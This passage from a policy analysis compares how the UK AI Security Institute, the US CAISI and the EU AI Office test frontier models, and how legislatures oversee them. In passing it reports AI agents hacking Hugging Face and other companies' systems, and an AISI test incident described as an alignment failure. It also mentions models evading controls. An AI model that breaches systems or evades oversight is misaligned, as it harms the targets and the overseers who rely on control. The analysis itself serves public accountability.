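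MPs could have asked for more. Three days before the statement, Chi Onwurah, who now chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. In the letter, which the committee published, she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. She did not mention AISI's own incident, which had been public for a month.

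AISI carried out the main review itself. In August it said it intended to commission an independent review from METR, the private evaluator, but had not settled the scope. AISI does not appear to have published any such review since. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. The National Cyber Security Centre helped AISI improve its security, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October AISI had made enough changes to resume most of its work.

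In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) then examined why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Anthropic carried out a separate analysis. The second investigation helps, but both investigators had a stake in the findings. AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had trained the model, so each could be tempted to put more of the blame on the other's work. An outside review would help settle how much each contributed, but nobody can currently require AISI to finish one. Parliament could impose that requirement by law, as it did for the railways when it created an independent branch to investigate serious accidents.

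### A delayed meeting and a public hearing

On the day of Narayan's statement, Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*. He wrote that the committee had asked in July to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. AISI had not confirmed a meeting until that week, and then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. He said this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

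AISI had an unusually difficult summer. It moved to the Cabinet Office in late July, discovered the incident a few days later and got a new director in August. But the committee was asking only for a meeting, not for confidential results, and it took almost two months to get a reply. Byrne asked for an answer by 15 September, copied the letter to Narayan and published it. Publicity often gets a committee an answer from a reluctant official body faster than its formal powers do.

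A hearing followed on 13 October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee raised the possibility of compulsory pre-release testing in its invitations to the companies, published in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). It asked whether companies should be allowed to decide for themselves if a model was powerful enough to need an independent test, and whether they would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents.

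The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels. The first consisted of researchers, including Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Koopman (2026) reported the most alarming part of their evidence in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*. MPs then asked policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta how they worked with AISI.

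De Zoete appeared last, alongside Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, and Alexandra Jones, a senior official from the business department. Because of this order, MPs could put the researchers' warnings to the companies straight away. But they could not put AISI's answers to the companies in the same session, which would have been a good way to test any disagreement over access. The three officials also had to share their time, and two of them had responsibilities far beyond AISI.

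After the hearing, Byrne said senior officials had admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act", according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee drew on the hearing for *Guardrails for growth*. The hearing did not produce the list of tests, refusals and rejected changes that Clark's committee had requested in 2024, but the business committee has kept its inquiry open and plans to return to unanswered questions.

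### The letter to the prime minister

AISI's most prominent public warning of 2026 was *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which was addressed to the prime minister, not to Parliament. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November. The next day, AISI published the letter on its website and Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee.

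The letter warned that AI could outpace human control and discussed companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. AISI wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

These judgements cover the whole field, and the passages quoted in public do not identify the models or test results behind them. An MP who wanted to check the reasoning would need to ask for that evidence. Still, the letter gave Parliament a rare assessment from AISI itself, under its directors' names, instead of a minister's summary.

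Burnham had a reason to welcome the publicity, because the warning supported his call for an international agreement. AISI might find it harder to publish a letter that criticised the government, for example for failing to introduce the law it had promised. As civil servants, de Zoete and Burnikell would normally need ministers' approval to release it. If ministers refused, MPs might not know the letter existed, and a freedom of information request might not produce it.

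## The US centre: testing under executive direction

Like AISI, the American testing body has no Act of its own. The Commerce Department set it up at President Biden's direction. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can direct a department to set up an institute, but it can impose duties on private companies only where a statute already gives the president that power.

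Biden's order of 30 October 2023 invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industries that matter to national defence, to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results to the government. But the new institute's testing depended on developers' consent. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute survived because the Commerce Department could keep running it inside NIST.

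### What NIST's statutes allow

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Under its governing statute, NIST researches measurement, develops test methods and helps industry write voluntary standards. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 extended this work to AI and directed NIST to produce a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. These laws let NIST hire testers, build benchmarks and publish results, but do not require any developer to supply a model. NIST's official web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, cites no statute and describes the centre's agreements with developers as voluntary.

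Congress has given NIST stronger powers in another field, which shows that a standards agency can have compulsory powers. Under a 2002 law passed after the collapse of the World Trade Center, NIST teams that investigate building failures can enter the site and subpoena evidence.

The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 also affects what NIST can reveal. It lets federal laboratories sign research agreements with companies, and forbids them to disclose trade secrets that a company supplies under such an agreement. According to NIST, CAISI has signed a research agreement of this kind with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation. If CAISI's testing agreements with developers take the same form, part of the secrecy around them has a basis in statute. Outsiders cannot check what form they take, because the government does not appear to have published their full text.

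### From safety institute to CAISI

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had for too long been "used under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre became industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, according to the innovation non-profit SSTI.

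The change of remit was smaller than Lutnick's language suggested. CAISI's evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and the old institute had already tested o1 on hacking and biology. CAISI puts more emphasis on foreign models, assessing the abilities of rival countries' systems and looking for hidden weaknesses such as backdoors. It also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This last task can conflict with testing, because a finding that an American model is dangerous could strengthen the case for the foreign rules that CAISI is supposed to oppose.

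In late September 2026 Trump adopted "super intelligence" as the official term for AI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. CAISI then changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's list of its functions is largely the same, with "SI" in place of "AI".

CAISI's leadership has been less stable than AISI's. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns became director. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head since. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

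### Agreements with developers

In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

Some of those developers joined in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and calls this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The agreements cover testing before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that CAISI had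 renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives. It is unclear what the companies gained or gave up under the new terms.

Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements without explaining why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The removal made an arrangement that already disclosed little even harder for outsiders to follow. It does not mean that the agreements ended, and in June the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still described CAISI's voluntary agreements with major developers as in place.

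### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a second route for testing unreleased models and put national security agencies in charge of it. In May, Trump had abandoned a draft that would have given the government 90 days with a model, according to Tom's Hardware. The final version limits this to 30 days.

The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with four steps:

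1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at hacking. They consult NIST and White House officials.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director sets the threshold and decides, after consulting other officials.
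3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and banking.

Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The public cannot see where the threshold lies, because the order defines a covered model only through the classified process.

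The order is also vague about who tests the model during the 30 days. Developers give access to "the Federal Government", and the order does not mention CAISI and lists NIST only as one of the bodies to be consulted. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that the new assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. This would make sense because CAISI already has testers and agreements with the companies. The NSA, however, has the legal authority and classified knowledge that CAISI lacks.

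Suppose a developer expects its next model to be unusually good at finding software flaws. In February it asks for an assessment, and the NSA's director decides that the order covers the model. The developer hands the model over on 1 March and plans to give it to a group of banks and power companies on 31 March. On 25 March officials discover that it can break into a control system that many power stations use. They can warn the power companies, help the manufacturer repair the system and ask the developer to wait. If the developer refuses, the order gives them no power to stop the release.

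Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can also avoid the process by never asking for an assessment. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials draw the criteria too narrowly or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems could become a target if they hold sensitive details about many models.

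The government has other means of pressure. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider the order alongside the June directive that made Anthropic take models offline. A company that has seen this happen may find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" review. Forceful action outside the order could therefore increase participation, but its terms would then depend on what officials might do next, which no published rule describes.

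### A framework without a public text

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was final, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The White House had invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a 4 August meeting about the tests. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

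The official did not say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also reported confirmation that the framework existed, but gave no details of its contents. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

The government could keep the benchmark's test questions classified and still publish the framework, including how a developer applies, how long each stage takes, whether a company can challenge a decision and who may see the developer's information. These details would help companies decide whether to take part and let Congress judge whether the agencies are following the order.

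The choice of trusted partners raises a similar problem. Early access to a powerful model is valuable to a bank or security company, both commercially and for its defences. In June OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration approved. Under the order, the government and developers select partners jointly, but the order contains no criteria. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that, without public criteria, nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible.

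### The limits on CAISI's reports

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes the newspaper's report to unnamed sources and describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees.

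Members of both parties objected. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role and the effort to protect critical infrastructure, but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on Chinese models help American businesses avoid unsafe products.

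In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that examines competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick. Khanna (2026) asked for specific justifications by 1 September for the changes of director, the removal of the web pages about testing agreements and the block on CAISI's reports.

CAISI still published some test results during the pause. It finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July and published it on 17 July (CAISI 2026). On 23 July, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research was therefore too broad for the whole period since June, but it is closer to the truth for the months after July, at least for test results. CAISI does not appear to have published a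 new assessment of any model since the one on Kimi K3, which it last updated on 12 August.

CAISI has continued to publish guidance, including practices for dealing with incidents during training and evaluation. On 24 November it opened a consultation on draft advice about measuring uplift, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Comments are open until 22 February 2027. Such guidance can improve other people's tests, but the public cannot learn from it how any particular model performed.

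### What CAISI has published on Chinese and American models

CAISI and its predecessor have published these main assessments of individual developers' models:

| Subject | Developer | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with AISI) | Anthropic, US | Published November 2024 |
| o1 (with AISI) | OpenAI, US | Published December 2024 |
| DeepSeek models | DeepSeek, China | Published September 2025 |
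| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China | Tested November 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | Published May 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | Published July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 (with AISI) | Moonshot AI, China | Published July 2026 |

Both reports on American models date from the Biden administration. CAISI does not appear to have published a full report devoted to an American model since it was renamed in June 2025, although it has continued to test such models. The imbalance therefore began well before the pause of June 2026.

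American models do appear in the Chinese reports, as comparisons. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes these scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on known flaws in Chrome's code engine) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive (capture-the-flag challenges) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

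In these figures, Anthropic's Mythos Preview did much better than the company's Opus 4.8 on all three tests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest on the capture-the-flag challenges. CAISI tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so the scores measure capability and do not describe the public products.

The report analyses the Chinese model in far more depth. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software engineering test that could not have been in its training data.

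CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks step by step. It answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI ran the safeguard tests on public versions of several American models too, but only as a baseline for judging GLM-5.2. It reported that the American models refused more often, but disclosed much less about the cases in which they failed.

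The text of the Kimi K3 assessment is less specific about American models. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that AISI had used to test Mythos Preview. The "most cyber-capable U.S. models", which the text does not name, reached 28.5 steps on average. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models did so on about half of the 41 tasks.

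Confidentiality and CAISI's remit are innocent explanations for part of the imbalance. GLM-5.2's weights are public, so CAISI needed no agreement with Z.ai and owed it no confidentiality, while an American developer that shares an unreleased model may want to limit what CAISI reveals. CAISI's remit also specifically includes rival countries' systems. But confidentiality is a weak reason for silence about an American model already on sale, since anyone can buy access and test it. CAISI has published scores for three named American models, which shows that it can release some results without giving attackers instructions.

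Even CAISI's assessments of Chinese models have become narrower in one respect. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish its findings "as appropriate". Khanna's letter cites reports that CAISI has stopped publishing such findings. Consistent with those reports, the GLM-5.2 assessment covers general ability, hacking, security and safeguards but has no section on censorship or propaganda. The need to protect American developers or conceal dangerous capabilities does not easily explain this omission.

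### The task force and the White House

On 29 September Trump met the heads of leading AI companies and announced a voluntary safety pact. He asked them for "tremendous self-policing". By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor their compliance. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, calls the pact the Accord on Super Intelligence and reports that six frontier developers are party to it.

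Trump then set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to put the pact into practice. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

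The task force started work in mid-October on a 120-day timetable and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Daws adds that Clayton may allow the industry to set up its own body for safety and security standards. None of these accounts gives the task force a role in testing models. An industry body could eventually take over some of CAISI's work on standards, but its members would set standards for their own products.

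Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could alter or play down findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen, with CAISI gaining influence inside the government but losing the freedom to say publicly what it found.

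### The security case for secrecy and the critics' replies

The administration has presented the order mainly as a matter of national security. The order states that advanced models bring new security considerations that require agencies to act together. A senior official later gave a similar reason for asking companies to withhold models from Britain.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret. Details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, and published test questions can end up in training data. A developer that knew the exact threshold for a covered model could also tune its model to score just below it. The NSA has long experience with these problems, and even Budd, who wants CAISI to publish, calls the NSA's expertise critical.

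This case is strongest for test questions and the details of attacks, and much weaker for a broad result after release. Budd's letter asks for a similar division, in which the NSA and CAISI work together and CAISI publishes what it safely can. NIST's description of the centre seems to allow for this, because it has CAISI lead "unclassified evaluations" and coordinate with the Defense Department and intelligence agencies.

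Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Readers could see that the joint report on o1 gave two different scores for the same test, but nobody outside the government could notice a similar error in a classified assessment. The Federation of American Scientists is particularly concerned that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

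The federation proposes keeping the benchmark classified but having research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, review the evaluation standards independently. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The federation accepts that another reviewer would add cost and time, which matters when the whole window is 30 days. Government officials would still make the final decision on each model, so the public would have to take individual results on trust. However, experts outside the NSA would have examined how the agency reached them.

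## Bills in Congress to write the US centre into law

Three proposals in Congress in 2026 would write CAISI into law. As drafted, or as their sponsors describe them, none would let CAISI test a model against the developer's wishes.

Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, announced their bill on 26 February in Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. They wanted comments on it before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Two weeks later Obernolte introduced a much shorter bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026). The House science committee advanced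 it unanimously on 25 June.

| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft | Future of AI Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Test American and rival countries' models; support voluntary standards | Similar work, plus licensing private verifiers | Voluntary standards, benchmarks, evaluations and shared test facilities |
| Power over developers | None | No right to test models, but large developers must hire a licensed verifier and report incidents | None in the sponsors' announcement |
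| Company information | Secret unless the company consents | Similar, with a separate exemption for audit reports | Not covered in the announcement |
| Reports to Congress | Annual | Annual, with further reports on incidents and legal gaps from 2028 | Not covered in the announcement |
| Money | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | No sum in the announcement |

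### A statutory centre with voluntary testing

H.R. 9363 would require the Commerce Secretary to establish the centre inside NIST within 60 days, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its director would set up a process for "voluntary agreements" with developers, covering classified and unclassified tests of risks to national or economic security, including hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The bill denies the director "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", so it would add no new options for responding to a developer that refused to hand over its next model.

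The bill would still improve the centre's position inside the government. Unlike the NSA under Executive Order 14409, the centre would have to publish, within 180 days, its definition of the models it covers. The director would be included in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The centre could share information with foreign counterparts such as AISI, but not with those in adversary countries.

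Developers would get strong protection for the information they share, which would give them a reason to be open with the centre. The centre could not publish a company's information without the company's consent, and the public could not obtain it through a freedom of information request. No federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. If a developer gave the centre internal records showing that its filters often miss questions about nerve agents, a state regulator could not act on those records and would have to find the weakness some other way.

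The rules on publishing test results are less clear. The director "may" publish any evaluation but is not obliged to, and might still need a developer's consent if the results reveal information that the developer supplied. The bill would give a director some legal support against an instruction like the reported pause on public reports in June. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, with no fixed term and no special protection from dismissal, so the bill would not have prevented the White House from removing Collin Burns after four days.

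Each year the Commerce Secretary would report to the House science committee and the Senate commerce committee on the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps, as well as foreign competition and new capabilities that affect national security. The report would not have to include the kind of details that a British select committee requested about AISI in 2024, such as which models it had tested and which developers had refused access.

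### Comparing the sums

Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 financial year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. H.R. 9363 would authorise twice that amount each year, and the Great American AI Act draft ten times as much. An authorisation only permits spending. Congress sets an agency's actual funding in separate appropriations laws, often below the authorised amount.

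Doubling CAISI's current budget would still leave it with about a quarter of what AISI had before the British government announced more money in October. With $100 million, CAISI would have slightly more than AISI had before that announcement.

Obernolte called the $20 million in H.R. 9363 "insufficient", Roll Call reports. At the committee's meeting, Obernolte proposed raising it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want a debate over funding to delay the bill.

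Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire under H.R. 9363. The bill would let the centre pay these experts up to the vice president's salary, outside the normal civil service rules, but it could appoint no more than 15. That is a small number for a centre that is supposed to cover hacking, biology and several other fields in its tests, and that competes with AI companies for staff.

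The larger sum would also have to pay for more work. The Great American AI Act draft would give CAISI 27 duties, from evaluating models to listing priority occupations for job training. The most demanding new duty would be to license and supervise private verifiers.

### How an independent verification organisation would work

An independent verification organisation is a private body that checks whether a developer is managing catastrophic risks adequately. The draft defines such risks as foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a model that helps someone make or release a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

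Only large developers would have to hire a verifier. The draft sets the threshold at more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, together with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The process would work as follows:

1. An organisation applies to CAISI for a licence and submits a plan of its tests and methods. CAISI must find that the organisation is independent of the AI industry and that the plan is adequate.
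2. Within a year of the Act, each large developer hires a licensed organisation, which then audits it every six months.
3. The developer provides unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It may impose reasonable security rules, but the auditor must report any limit that matters.
4. The auditor sends CAISI its findings and recommends fixes.
5. Within 30 days, the developer tells CAISI how it is responding and includes the auditor's signed opinion on whether the response is adequate.

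A developer that refused to hire a verifier or give it access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. CAISI could order extra audits and demand the full reports and supporting material. It could therefore legally require information that it now gets only by agreement, although the information would come through a private organisation. CAISI's own testing of models would remain voluntary.

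These compulsory audits would also follow the calendar rather than model releases. Suppose a verifier completes its audit in January and the developer launches a much more capable model in March. The developer would have to publish its own risk assessments by the launch date, and the verifier would have to warn CAISI within seven days of deciding that its January findings no longer held. But the draft would not require a new audit, or any other evaluation by someone outside the company, before the launch.

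### Who chooses and pays the verifier

The developer would choose its verifier from the licensed organisations and would normally pay it. A verifier that wanted to keep a large customer would then have a reason to avoid findings that would delay a product. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created mortgage investments paid the agencies to rate them.

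The standard verifiers would apply makes this conflict worse. Under the draft, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent organisations could disagree widely about both the benefits and the risk. If one recommended restricting a model expected to produce medical advances and the other thought the model's filters were sufficient, the developer could hire the second next time. The draft does not prohibit this, although CAISI could write rules about it.

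CAISI would have some ways to discourage lenient verifiers. It would set rules on conflicts of interest, require verifiers to disclose their funding and order repeat audits to check their findings. It would also have to revoke the licence of any verifier whose verified models proved inadequately protected. That threat should matter to an organisation whose business depends on its licence, but CAISI would need enough expertise to recognise a poor audit.

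Lawsuits would add little discipline, because the draft gives licensed verifiers immunity from claims over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury. Without some protection, perhaps few organisations would accept work that could expose them to billions of dollars in damages. But this immunity would also protect verifiers that were merely careless.

CAISI could instead assign each developer a verifier and pay the verifier from an industry levy. The draft already lets CAISI charge developers fees to recover its own costs, so this would not require an entirely new source of money. Developers would still bear the cost but could no longer reward a lenient verifier with more work.

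### The FRONTIER Act

Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that Obernolte, Trahan and other members introduced the draft's provisions on frontier models as a separate bill in July. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, would license verifiers. Verification would be compulsory only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

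Developers would still choose their own verifiers, and the bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to the under secretary. For a separate annual audit of whether developers follow their own safety plans, the bill forbids auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the result. Even with a fixed fee, an auditor would still have an interest in being hired again. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on verifiers' independence, apparently with this problem in mind.

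The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The other proposals do not include this power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. Developers could challenge an order in court, and violations could cost them up to $10 million a day.

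If Congress passed this bill and H.R. 9363, the Commerce Department would have a testing centre with no powers and a regulator that had no right of its own to test models. The two might struggle to work together. For example, if a developer voluntarily showed the centre evidence that a model can evade its controls, H.R. 9363 would forbid governments from using that evidence to regulate the company's related activity. This could prevent the Secretary from relying on it for an emergency order. Congress would probably need to add an exception for imminent danger.

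### The case for permanence and the objections

Supporters mostly argue for a permanent centre on economic and security grounds. Cantwell said the Future of AI Innovation Act would help the United States lead in AI "for decades to come", according to Sen. Todd Young's announcement. Another argument is that CAISI's frequent changes of name and leadership make it harder to recruit experts or plan research that takes years. An Act would at least set its name and main functions in law.

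Neither House text would make the centre permanent. H.R. 9363 would expire after five years and the Great American AI Act draft after three. An expiry date forces Congress to reconsider a law in a fast-moving field, but it also gives opponents a chance to end the centre by doing nothing. That weakens the main protection the centre is supposed to gain from being written into law.

The strongest objections concern other parts of the Great American AI Act draft. The draft would stop states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports opposition from unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group argued the plan did too little about the dangers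 of advanced AI. These objections are related, because weak federal rules are a greater concern when states lose their own.

The FRONTIER Act narrows the conflict but does not remove it. According to Trahan's summary, the bill would block new state requirements on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and it targets laws in California, New York and Illinois. H.R. 9363 leaves state laws in place, which may partly explain its unanimous support in committee.

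### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these proposals appears to have become law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. As of mid-November, AIP's tracking page for H.R. 9363, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), listed no action since the June committee vote.

The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July and went to two House committees the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action in early September. According to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026), Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, had pressed for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing models after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The Great American AI Act does not appear to have gone beyond a draft as a complete package,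 and the Future of AI Innovation Act does not appear to have passed the Senate.

Congress could also write the centre into law through the annual defence bill, which it passes almost every year and often uses for unrelated measures. It used a defence bill to enact the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which H.R. 9363 would amend. The House text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, has nine divisions. None is specifically about AI, but the last, "Other Matters", could include a provision on CAISI. The list of divisions does not show whether the bill contains one. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

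## The EU AI Office: legal powers and a legal duty of confidentiality

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a developer to give it access to a general-purpose AI model and can fine the developer for refusing. Neither AISI nor CAISI can do that. The Commission uses these powers through its AI Office, which supervises developers and can test their models.

Like its British and American counterparts, the AI Office began without a law of its own. *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) set it up inside the European Commission's technology department. Its powers come from the EU AI Act, which the European Parliament and national governments adopted a few months later. Article 88, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), gives the Commission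 "exclusive powers" to supervise developers of general-purpose AI models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office.

The office's staff work for the Commission, not for an independent agency, and the Commission takes the formal decisions, such as fines. The Commission could rename or reorganise the office, but only a new EU law could remove the powers.

Developers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

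The EU also amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), this law postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, but the powers over general-purpose models applied on schedule. Under the amendments, the office now also supervises AI systems made by the same company as the model inside them (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

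### The articles in order of use

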